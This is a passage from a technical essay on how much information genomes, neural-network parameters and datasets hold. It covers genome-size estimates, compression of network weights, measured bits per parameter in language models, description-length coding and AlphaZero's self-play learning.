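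One objection is that most of the genome has nothing to do with intelligence. Only about 1 per cent of it, or 8 megabytes, codes directly for proteins, although other parts control when cells make those proteins. Much of the rest consists of repeated sequences, some of which seem to exist only because they are good at copying themselves. Genome length is also a poor guide to an animal's complexity. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, lists the lungfish genome at 2 × 10¹¹ bits, some thirty times the human figure, and the pufferfish genome at less than a quarter of the zebrafish's.

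Dynomight proposes measuring the shortest DNA that would still produce the same kind of person, and guesses that it would be 2 to 25 per cent of the present length. Dynomight's final range of 60 to 750 megabytes counts the two bits per base pair twice, so the correct range is 30 to 375 megabytes for both copies of the genome, or about half that for one. Much of this shorter genome would still be for building other parts of the body, such as livers and bones, and even the part for the brain includes a lot besides learning. The online essay *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* describes hundreds or perhaps thousands of small cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem, with innate connections for jobs such as producing less body heat during starvation.

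Smith went further and estimated that a blueprint for human intelligence needs only 6 or 81 kilobytes. Smith put the network of interacting proteins through which DNA acts at 2.4 or 32 million bits, depending on what one includes, and assigned 2 per cent of it to intelligence. Both steps are questionable. The 2 per cent is Smith's own estimate, and it covers only what distinguishes humans from unintelligent animals, so the blueprint assumes an animal's brain, which a machine's designer starts without.

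The opposite objection is that the genome is too small a measure, because DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* argues that genetic "encoding" is a metaphor that works only when conditions outside the genome are normal, and that those conditions can change the course of development. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) describes how cells adjust their genes from moment to moment in response to signals from their surroundings.

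This objection is correct in principle. A program's length always depends on the machine that runs it, and the egg cell is the machine that runs the genome. Chemistry also carries out many steps that the genome doesn't have to spell out, such as folding each protein into shape. Moving a program to another machine adds at most the length of a second program that imitates the old machine on the new one, but nobody has measured that length for a cell. The objection matters less in practice because most of the cell's machinery serves every kind of tissue, and a computer does not need to imitate a cell to run a learning program. So 775 megabytes is a plausible ceiling for the inherited part of human intelligence, and probably a very loose one, but it is not a proven bound on the length of an equivalent computer program.

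### Growing a network from a short code

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, argued that most animal behaviour is innate, and that having to pass a brain's wiring through a "genomic bottleneck" favours compact designs that let animals learn quickly. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how far such compression can go in artificial networks.

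They used a small network to generate the weights of a large one. In the handwritten-digit task, each neuron in the large network had a ten-bit label. The small network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produced all the large network's weights. They trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times. They then tested the rebuilt network before any further training.

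| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on either task. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the score fell to that level, so the small network had captured the arrangement of the weights and not just their typical sizes. In the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million parameters kept nearly all its skill at 492-fold compression and still played very well at about 3,500-fold. A simulated running animal was harder, and the main result used only 4.9-fold compression, with performance declining modestly beyond that.

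Compression also seemed to keep the more general features. The 92-fold compressed code from the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as a direct copy of all the weights did. When only the first layer was transferred, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 for the direct copy. Transferring the last two layers slowed learning, presumably because those layers were specific to the photographs.

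These ratios are large, but they are far short of the 160,000-fold gap between the human genome and the cortex, and the tasks are simple. What the networks inherited also differs from what a child inherits. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a skill. The compressed networks started with a higher score but then learned at the same rate as networks that started from random weights. They learned by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces error, and the code for it was not counted. The compression also shrinks only the network's description. To read a digit, the machine still has to expand 1,973 parameters into 636,010 and run the full network.

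### Source code and learned weights

In current AI systems, the learning code is tiny compared with the trained model. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a deliberately simple program, can train a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. The code defining the model and the training loop take about 300 lines each, or roughly 25 kilobytes together. The trained weights take up 248 megabytes at 16 bits each, about ten thousand times as much. The 25 kilobytes exclude the large software libraries the program relies on, but those libraries are general tools and contain no knowledge of English.

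If the genome corresponds to anything in such a system, it is closer to the source code than to the weights, although it also specifies some innate behaviour that a programmer would have to add. The source code need not grow with the model, since changing one line can double the number of layers and the space the weights need.

Some people therefore hope that the core of general intelligence is a very short program. A theorem in Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) seems to rule this out. Legg considered programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much time, memory and data that takes. Legg asked how complex a predictor must be to learn every sequence with a description length of up to n bits.

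The proof turns a predictor against itself. Take any predictor p and write a program that runs p on the sequence so far, then outputs the opposite of whatever p predicts. By construction, p gets every symbol of this sequence wrong. The new program is only slightly longer than p, since it consists of p and a few extra instructions. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as complex as itself. If p can learn all sequences of complexity up to n, the one that defeats it must have a complexity above n, and so

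K(p) > n − c,

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for p and c is a constant that does not depend on n. Legg also constructed a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that succeeds, so the bound is nearly exact.

The theorem implies that a one-megabyte learner cannot be fully general, because some sequence with a one-megabyte description will always defeat it. But such sequences are extraordinarily hard to compute. Legg showed that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once n is large enough. It is hard to think of a practical task that this leaves out.

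Legg's predictor is short but extremely slow. After reading n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that matches the sequence so far. With n = 100, it runs up to 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, so a single prediction can take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. Smith describes a similarly short "universal" intelligence and concedes that it would take a very long time to do anything interesting.

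Legg points out that the theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time. A short, fast learner must then fail on some sequences that short, fast programs can generate. It can still be useful if it is good at the kinds of regularity found in the real world, such as objects that persist. The theorem gives no figure for how much code this takes, but the human genome suggests that several hundred megabytes would be ample, subject to the doubts about the cell's contribution.

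### Cotra's genome anchor

Ajeya Cotra used the genome more directly in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI might arrive. One of the report's estimates, the genome anchor, assumes that such a system has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019, had twice that many parameters.

Cotra reasoned that evolution resembles a training process. Evolution keeps the variations in DNA that work, much as training keeps the parameter changes that reduce error. On this analogy the genome corresponds to the parameters, and its length indicates how many of them a search has to get right. Cotra expected the resulting system to use each of its 750 million parameters far more heavily than current networks do, because it would do about as much computation per second as a brain. Each trial in training would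 also be long, because the success of a genome becomes clear only after an animal has grown up and tried to reproduce.

Critics object that this confuses the learner with the learned model. Evolution produced an infant that needs years of experience to become a competent adult. A language model's parameters hold what it has learned from its data, so they correspond to the adult's synapses, not the genome. A smaller problem is that the units don't match. A byte of DNA holds up to 8 bits and a parameter holds about 3.6, so matching the genome's information would take about 1.7 billion parameters instead of 750 million.

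The criticism is decisive against the anchor as an estimate of a finished model's size, but weaker against Cotra's use of it, which was to estimate how much computation training would take. If engineers searched over learning systems and let each candidate learn for years before scoring it, the number of quantities they had to adjust could be close to the length of a genome, because the search would not include what each candidate learned during its trial. But each candidate would still need somewhere to store what it learned, and the genome's length does not limit how much storage that takes. Developers of language models also do not train them this way. They write the learning program by hand and use gradient descent to adjust the weights that hold the knowledge, so the number of weights they need depends on how much the model has to learn and how much each weight can hold.

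## How much information can one parameter hold?

A parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information. Trained networks hold far less, and careful measurements on language models mostly give between 2 and 4 bits per parameter.

A hard disk stores each bit in its own place and reads it back directly, but a network given a question computes the answer from thousands of weights. Changing the last few digits of one weight hardly ever alters the answer, so those digits hold little recoverable information. Each weight also contributes to many answers, so training cannot adjust it for one fact without disturbing others.

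In theory, each parameter could hold much more information. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer, the design behind current language models, needs only about √N parameters to memorise N yes-or-no answers. For a million answers that is roughly a thousand parameters, so each would have to hold about a thousand bits. No number format in ordinary use is that precise, and ordinary training is not expected to find such precise values.

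### Two patterns per weight

The oldest result concerns a single artificial neuron, or perceptron. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is positive and no otherwise. Suppose we give it P random input patterns and choose the right answer for each by flipping a coin. There are 2ᴾ possible sets of answers. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of them some choice of weights can produce:

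C(P, N) = 2 × [ (P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1) ].

A neuron with two inputs can produce all 4 possible sets of answers for two patterns, 6 of the 8 for three, 8 of the 16 for four, and 10 of the 32 for five. The share is always exactly half when there are twice as many patterns as inputs (P = 2N). *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) defines the capacity as this halfway point, which is reasonable because the share drops sharply around it when a neuron has many inputs. By Cover's formula, a neuron with 10,000 inputs can learn 99.8 per cent of the possible sets of answers for 19,600 patterns, but only 0.3 per cent for 20,400.

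Each coin flip is one bit, so the capacity is two bits per weight. This limit holds even though Cover's count allows the weights to be infinitely precise. The weights define a flat boundary between yes and no, and such a boundary can divide a set of points in only a limited number of ways. Elizabeth Gardner reached the same number in 1988 by using methods from physics to calculate what fraction of all weight settings fits the patterns.

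The number two applies to random patterns. Capacity can be higher when patterns resemble each other, but *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* shows that it can also fall below two if similar patterns need different answers. In the extreme case, the neuron cannot learn even one pair of opposite patterns that need the same answer. A language model has many layers and chooses among thousands of tokens, so there is no obvious reason for it to have the same capacity per weight as one neuron.

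### Counting facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a language model can store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Ignoring the name, one person's facts contain

log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits.

A program turned the facts into short biographies, picking one of 50 sentence templates for each fact and shuffling the order. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained networks from scratch on the biographies and measured the surprise that remained at the words stating a fact. They ignored the rest of the sentence, since a phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance" says nothing about the person. Leaving out the names, the knowledge a network holds about N people is

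N × (47.6 − s) bits,

where s is the remaining surprise per person. If a network knows everything except the employer, and guesses evenly among the 263 possibilities, s is about 8 and the network gets credit for 39.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li also gave credit for knowing which of 160 million possible names were in the dataset, which adds between 3 and 14 bits per person, depending on how many people there are.

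When training presented each person's facts 1,000 times, networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Any network that needed 1.8 bits per parameter or less to hold the whole dataset learned it almost perfectly. The design of the network made little difference. A transformer has attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Networks without feed-forward layers did just as well, although many researchers thought facts were stored in those layers.

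The number of repetitions mattered more. With 100 presentations instead of 1,000, the capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Irrelevant data reduced it much further. When seven-eighths of the training text described 100 million other people, who each appeared less than once on average, the networks stored about a twentieth as much about the people who appeared 100 times as they did without the irrelevant text. Putting a special marker at the start of the useful biographies reduced the loss to a factor of two. So a model trained on the open web could fall well short of 2 bits per parameter, particularly for facts that rarely appear there.

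Stored facts are not always usable. Allen-Zhu and Li taught their networks to answer direct questions about half the people, then asked them about the other half. The networks did well, though those filled to their limit were modestly less accurate. But when a person's biography had the same wording every time, the networks stored nearly as many bits and could answer almost none of the questions.

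Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the weights to fewer bits after training. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 reduced capacity by almost nothing, so an 8-bit weight can hold 2 bits of knowledge, a quarter of the 8-bit maximum. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, though a network trained to work with 4-bit weights might keep more.

"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" also tested mixture-of-experts networks, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. These networks used just 8.8 per cent of their parameters for each token, but dense networks stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter, counting all parameters. This supports using the total parameter count when estimating how much a sparse model such as DeepSeek's can store.

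### Random strings

Biographies contain language patterns as well as facts. Morris and colleagues removed those patterns by training networks on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore contains 11 bits, and each string 704. Since no string helps to predict another, a network can reduce the number of bits needed to encode its training strings only by memorizing them. The researchers made the dataset larger until the total information stored stopped rising, and took the highest total as the network's capacity.

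Across 16 shapes, networks stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. Individual shapes ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 at 16-bit precision, so the familiar figure of 3.6 is a rough average.

The study includes models from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the runs that measured capacity used models from about 100,000 to 20 million. Applying 3.6 bits per parameter to a model with 8 billion parameters, as is common, extrapolates to a model 400 times larger than the largest in those runs. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is supported by results at half a billion parameters, closer to the size of the models people use.

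One caption in the study almost certainly has "megabytes" where it should have "megabits", an error of a factor of eight. It gives a network of 6.86 million parameters a capacity of 23.9 megabytes, but the table of results gives about 25 million bits, or 3.1 megabytes. The caption's figure would also imply 28 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit number can hold.

When a dataset of random strings exceeds the network's capacity, the network stores either a little information about many strings or a lot about a few. The total stored fell with the very largest datasets. One network stored only about 55 per cent of its usual total when the dataset had 8 million strings. The likely cause is too few repetitions, as with the biographies, because the training run could present each string only about 250 times.

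Real text behaves differently because it has patterns to learn. If the dataset is small, the network memorises all of it. As the dataset approaches the network's capacity, predictions of new text get worse, then improve quickly once the dataset is clearly larger than that capacity. Researchers call this rise and fall in error double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can no longer store each example separately has to save space by using what the examples have in common. Their measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it.

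### Facts at two bits, strings at three and a half

The language in the biographies takes up some capacity of its own, but Basareh and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this explains the gap between the two results. They trained networks on bare triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France), with one token for each item. They searched for the smallest network that could learn every fact in a set, tuned the training far more thoroughly than earlier studies had, and allowed up to 40,000 repetitions. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, they still found only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

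However, they required perfect recall, whereas Morris and colleagues gave credit for partial knowledge. The tasks also give the network different amounts of context. Late in a random string, it can use dozens of earlier tokens to identify the string, but it has to recall a fact from only a name and a relation. Nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences. For estimates about factual knowledge, 2 bits per parameter is the safer figure.

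Basareh and colleagues describe their own result very differently, as capacity that grows exponentially. This refers to the network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. The width d needed for N facts follows

d ≈ 2.76 ln(N + 81) − 10.1,

so a small increase in width allows many more facts. But the network also needs a table with one row of d numbers for every token, and more facts mean more tokens. Their largest set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 things, at 14 bits a fact, or 700,000 bits in total. A network of width 19 could learn it. That network had 4,617 parameters in its layers and about 316,000 in its table, which gives 2.2 bits per parameter overall. Leaving out the table would give 152 bits per parameter, far above any ceiling set by precision. The exponential growth in width is real, but it does not show that large language models can hold more facts per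 parameter than people had thought.

### Adding a few parameters to a finished model

Developers often customise a model by freezing its weights and training a small add-on called an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the smallest adapter (rank 1) has 2,000 parameters instead of a million. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the capacity of adapters with the random-string method.

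| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter after 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on feed-forward layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

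The result for the whole network agrees well with the 3.83 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found at the same precision. The adapter results show that a parameter's capacity depends on its location in the network. Two adapters of nearly equal size differed in capacity by half because one acted on the feed-forward layers and the other on the attention layers. Capacity also depends on the frozen network to which the adapter is attached. An adapter on an untrained network stored only 0.71 bits per parameter because the network's output was too weak to make any token likely. Adding one trainable number to scale the output raised this to 3.23 bits.

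All of these figures are lower bounds, because they were still rising by 2 to 7 per cent with each doubling of training time. A short run can underestimate the final value by a third.

Capacity is also a poor predictor of how much a network will learn from a given kind of training. Tan and colleagues planted secret codes among the training examples for an adapter with 2.2 million parameters. When trained on the right answers, the adapter stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit codes and 60 per cent of that in eight-digit ones. When only rewarded for correct guesses, it stored none. The adapter had plenty of room in both cases, but it guessed a code correctly so rarely that the rewards gave it almost nothing to learn from, an example of Turing's limit on teaching by reward.

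### Contexts with several good continuations

A question about someone's birthday has one right answer, but ordinary text is less definite. After "the cat sat on the", the next word could be "mat", "floor" or "couch", and a good model should give each a suitable probability. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, worked out what this costs in a model's output layer, the final matrix that turns an internal summary of the text into a probability for each token. If the summary has h numbers and the vocabulary has d tokens, the layer has h × d weights. The number of contexts it can store is roughly proportional to

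hd / k,

where k is the number of equally likely next tokens. The contexts share the same weights and interfere with one another. A context with k continuations affects the scores of k tokens and so causes about k times as much interference. With ten plausible continuations per context, the layer can store about a tenth as many contexts.

This does not necessarily mean that each parameter holds less information. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, and picking a set of ten takes 134 bits, nearly nine times as many. Most of the extra capacity is needed because there is more information to store.

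The evidence from complete language models is less exact. Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on word sequences whose true probabilities they knew. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the more ambiguous ones had a higher KL divergence, which is the extra surprise from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. They saw the same trend in a model with 1 billion parameters, using a larger model's predictions as a stand-in for the true probabilities. These tests confirm that ambiguous contexts are harder to learn, but the k-fold increase in the parameters needed comes from the analysis of the output layer.

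### Wikipedia in 7 billion parameters, Wikidata in a trillion

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li say this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates that memorising Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. The two claims seem to disagree by a factor of more than a hundred.

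The first claim depends on a guess. Allen-Zhu and Li count 4.5 billion words in English Wikipedia and estimate at most 16 billion in textbooks. They believe, but did not measure, that these words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word. The full text of Wikipedia takes about 27 billion bits, at six characters per word and Shannon's estimate of one bit per character. The model could therefore hold Wikipedia's facts if they make up no more than half of those bits, which is plausible because much of the rest is choice of wording. Including the textbooks raises the total to 123 billion bits, and nearly nine-tenths of that must be wording or repetition for the claim to hold. Each fact would also have to appear about 1,000 times in training, which is unlikely for obscure facts such as the population of a small village.

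The second claim is about Wikidata, a much larger collection. Lu and colleagues put it at 15 billion triples, more than three for every word in English Wikipedia. A model with 14 billion bits of storage would have less than one bit per triple. If the answer in a typical triple takes 30 bits, enough to pick one out of a billion, the database holds 450 billion bits. Storing it would take 225 billion parameters at 2 bits each, or 450 billion at the 1 bit that Allen-Zhu and Li found after 100 presentations of each fact.

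The remaining factor of two or so probably comes from how Lu and colleagues trained their networks. They assumed 100 passes through the data, although capacity in their tests kept rising until about 1,000 passes. Their networks also saved no space on redundant facts. Learning a fact in both directions, from company to director and from director to company, took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. Basareh and colleagues saw the same waste when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, but not when they tuned the training more fully. The trillion is also an extrapolation from networks of at most half a billion parameters. It is a reasonable estimate of what ordinary training would need, but it is not a minimum.

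### A lifetime's memory in 500 million parameters

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 10⁹ bits that Landauer thought an adult remembers would fit in about 280 million parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter measured for facts, they would need 500 million, which would fit in a one-gigabyte file if stored at 16 bits per parameter. A network of that size would have room for a billion bits of arbitrary facts, equivalent to about 21 million of the invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li came within a factor of two of demonstrating this when they trained a network of about 255 million parameters on 10 million biographies, which contain roughly 500 million bits. The training took eight and a half days on 64 processors.

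But a network filled with biographies can only recite them and answer questions about them. Landauer's figure leaves out the ability to read, talk and reason, so the calculation includes no parameters for those abilities, which also take up space. Lu and colleagues found that networks memorised fewer facts when they were also trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The sum also leaves out whatever a network needs to learn as people do. People can recognise a picture after seeing it once for six seconds, while a network needs about 1,000 presentations to store 2 bits per parameter. People also learn things one after another over many years. Lu and colleagues trained a network to recall who wrote various books, which it did 76 per cent of the time. After they trained it on the longitudes of companies, it recalled none of the writers. Even when a network sees all its data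 together, matching its capacity to the size of the dataset may be a bad choice. In Morris and colleagues' experiments with real text, networks predicted new text worst when the dataset was about as large as their capacity.

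## How much of a dataset is there to learn?

Suppose one million-bit file records flips of a fair coin and another contains the first million binary digits of pi. Both look random. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the coin-flip file can reproduce it, so it holds as much information as its length allows. But studying it would not help anyone predict the next flip. A short program can print the digits of pi, and anyone who finds that program can also predict every later digit.

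Most real datasets contain some regularities and a great deal of chance detail, and only the regularities help with new cases. A file's information content includes both, so it does not measure how much a learner could take from the file.

### The two-part code

The usual way to separate the two is a two-part code, which Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004). The code first describes a hypothesis H about the data D, then describes the data with the hypothesis's help. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises

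L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed for everything it leaves open. An elaborate hypothesis can fit every accident in the data, but stating it then costs more bits than it saves. For the fair coin, the best hypothesis takes a few bits and leaves a million bits of detail. For pi, the program is the hypothesis and leaves no detail at all.

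A coin that lands heads a quarter of the time falls in between. Its entropy is 0.811 bits per flip, so a million flips take about 811,000 bits to record once the receiver knows the bias. Stating the exact number of heads would take another 20 bits, since it could be anything from zero to a million. But chance typically moves that number by about 430 either way, so the data cannot fix the bias more finely than about 0.0004, and rounding it by that much lengthens the rest of the code by less than one bit. That leaves roughly a thousand values worth distinguishing, and picking one takes

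½ log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 10 bits.

Those 10 bits are all there is to learn from the file. They are useful because someone who assumed the coin was fair would need 189,000 more bits to record the same flips.

A hypothesis with k parameters takes about (k/2) log₂ n bits to specify when it is fitted to n observations. A hundred parameters fitted to a million observations take about 1,000 bits, and quadrupling the number of observations adds one bit per parameter.

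The formula assumes that the data determine every parameter separately, but in large networks many different settings of the weights make nearly the same predictions. As a result, for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, it gives 22 bits per parameter, about six times what Morris and colleagues measured.

### Information about the future

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby reached the same formula in *Predictability, complexity and learning* (2001) by asking how much the past reveals about the future. They called this quantity predictive information. The entropy of N successive observations splits into two terms,

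S(N) = S₀N + S₁(N).

S₀ is the surprise that each new observation brings, no matter how many came before it. S₁ grows more slowly than N and equals the predictive information. For the biased coin, S₀N is 811,000 bits and S₁ is about 10 bits.

The useful share of the data therefore shrinks as the data grow, from about one bit in 80,000 after a million coin flips to about one in 54 million after a billion.

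How fast S₁ grows depends on how much there is to learn. Bialek and colleagues simulated chains of a billion tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, each magnet influenced only its neighbours, always with the same strength. The predictive information stayed constant, because only the last magnet helps to predict the next. In the second, the strength changed every 400,000 magnets, so an observer had one number to learn, and the predictive information grew with the logarithm of N, as it does for the coin. In the third, distant magnets also influenced each other. An observer who watched for longer could detect weaker influences, and the predictive information grew as a power of N. The total entropy grew linearly in all three. Bialek and colleagues saw hints that language behaves like the third chain, which would mean that a reader can always learn more from a longer text,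 though less per page.

### Adding up the losses

For a neural network, researchers estimate the structural information from the course of training, using a method called prequential coding. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the method to work by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Jorma Rissanen. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's predictions, which takes a number of bits equal to the network's loss on that batch. Both then train on the batch in the same way, so their networks stay identical, and the sender encodes the next batch using slightly better predictions. At the end, the receiver has all the data and the trained network, even though the sender transmitted no weights.

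The total length is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting what the finished network would need for the same data leaves an estimate of what the network learned:

Σ (loss on batch i before training on it − final network's loss on batch i).

On a graph, this is the area between the falling loss curve and its final level. If a model's loss averages 3.6 bits per token over a billion training tokens and finishes at 3.1, the estimate is 500 million bits, or about 62 megabytes. The area is large only when the loss falls gradually over a long stretch of training. It is almost zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once.

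The method also gives the right answer for the coin. A simple predictor estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2), which starts at a half and settles near a quarter. Over a million flips, its excess is 9.8 bits.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used prequential coding to compress the labels of a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Encoding the labels without any prediction takes 199,000 bits. When the sender and receiver both had the images, prequential coding took 4,100 bits, and the trained network read 99.5 per cent of new digits correctly. The network therefore learned at most about 4,100 bits from the labels.

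Subtracting the final loss is a rule of thumb. Each of the two code lengths is only an upper limit, and the difference between two upper limits may not be an upper limit, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since proved that the prequential excess is an upper limit on the description length of a network's parameters, as long as the code for the parameters is based on what the training algorithm tends to produce.

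*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) gives a tighter measure. The method trains a student network on text it generates itself, and a teacher network trained on real data picks which samples to use. A record of the picks is enough to rebuild the student. Recording each pick takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so the record stays short when their predictions are similar, however random the text is.

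For language models trained with the most compute-efficient balance of size and data, the record came to about 1 bit per parameter, and less in larger models. That is well below the measured capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. When Qiu and colleagues compared models with the same loss, the larger ones had shorter records, so parameter counts do not always show which of two models has learned more. The record describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. It also never shrinks when the student forgets something, so the true figure may be even lower.

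### Learners with limited computing power

The ideal two-part code allows unlimited time to run the program it finds. A real learner has limited computing time, and a network trained on the digits of pi would probably predict them no better than chance, even though a short program can generate them.

Finzi and colleagues built the budget into the definition. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they take the one that minimises

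|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data X with its predictions. They call |P| for the winning program the epiplexity of the data. It is the structural information available to a learner with that much computing power, and the second term is what still looks random to that learner.

The clearest case is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long sequence that no practical test can tell from noise. In classical information theory, a million bits generated from a 128-bit seed contain at most 128 bits of entropy. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for a learner with realistic limits on computation, such a sequence has nearly a million bits of randomness and almost no structure.

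They also trained networks on cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and a rule determined each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify any rule. The networks had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 they learned the pattern almost at once, and under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, and the estimated amount of structure was much higher than under the other two rules. All three rules can be described in eight bits, so the length of a rule doesn't predict how much a limited learner can learn from its output.

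For natural data, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. In the limit of unlimited model size, the structural information in D tokens is

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β) nats,

where β and D₀ are constants that describe how quickly more data reduces the loss. The constants they list give these figures for a trillion tokens:

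| Data | Structural information | Remaining detail | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 11 GB | 333 GB | 3.3% |
| Video, as codes for small patches | 0.9 GB | 208 GB | 0.4% |
| Small images, pixel by pixel | 0.6 GB | 416 GB | 0.2% |

For text, β is 0.285, so the structure grows as D to the power 0.715, the kind of growth that Bialek and colleagues suspected. Ten times as much text has about five times as much structure. Fifteen trillion tokens would have about 78 gigabytes of structure, including facts that recur often enough to help with prediction. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model would need about 170 billion parameters to hold all of it. These estimates are probably too high, because prequential estimates tend to be several times larger than requential ones, and the formula is extrapolated well beyond the experiments behind it. But 78 gigabytes is far more than the 3.6 gigabytes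 that a model with 8 billion parameters can hold, so such a model probably misses some of the structure in its training text as well as most of the detail.

Extra structure is not always useful. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess records that gave the moves followed by the final position, and others on records that gave the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the networks that had to do it ended with a higher loss but more structural information. After further training, they were no better at chess puzzles but clearly better at judging which side was likely to win. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses estimates of epiplexity during training to choose and generate data.

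### What AlphaZero learned from the rules of chess

The game-playing program AlphaZero started with almost no data. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess from the rules, which fit in a few hundred bytes, without any human games. Its network took in a position and produced a probability for each move and an expected result. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search of 800 simulations of how the game might continue. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's output and its expected result closer to the game's outcome, and the improved network guided the next games.

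AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It rediscovered the twelve openings most popular with human players, and it lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion program that experts had refined by hand.

AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters, and classical information theory seems to leave no source for what they contain. Running a fixed procedure f on an input x cannot produce something with a much longer description than the two together:

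K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where K is the length of the shortest description and c is a small constant. Here x is the rules of chess and f is the training program. The random choices made during self-play do not get round the limit, because a pseudorandom generator can supply them all from a short seed. The trained network therefore has a description hardly longer than the code that trained it.

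The theorem is right, but a player with one minute to move cannot use that description, because unpacking it means repeating nine hours of self-play on some 5,000 specialised processors. With unlimited computing power, a short program could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. A player who cannot do that needs to know which positions tend to win and which moves are worth examining, and this knowledge takes many bits to write down. Computation can therefore create structural information for a learner with limited computing power, though not for one with unlimited power.

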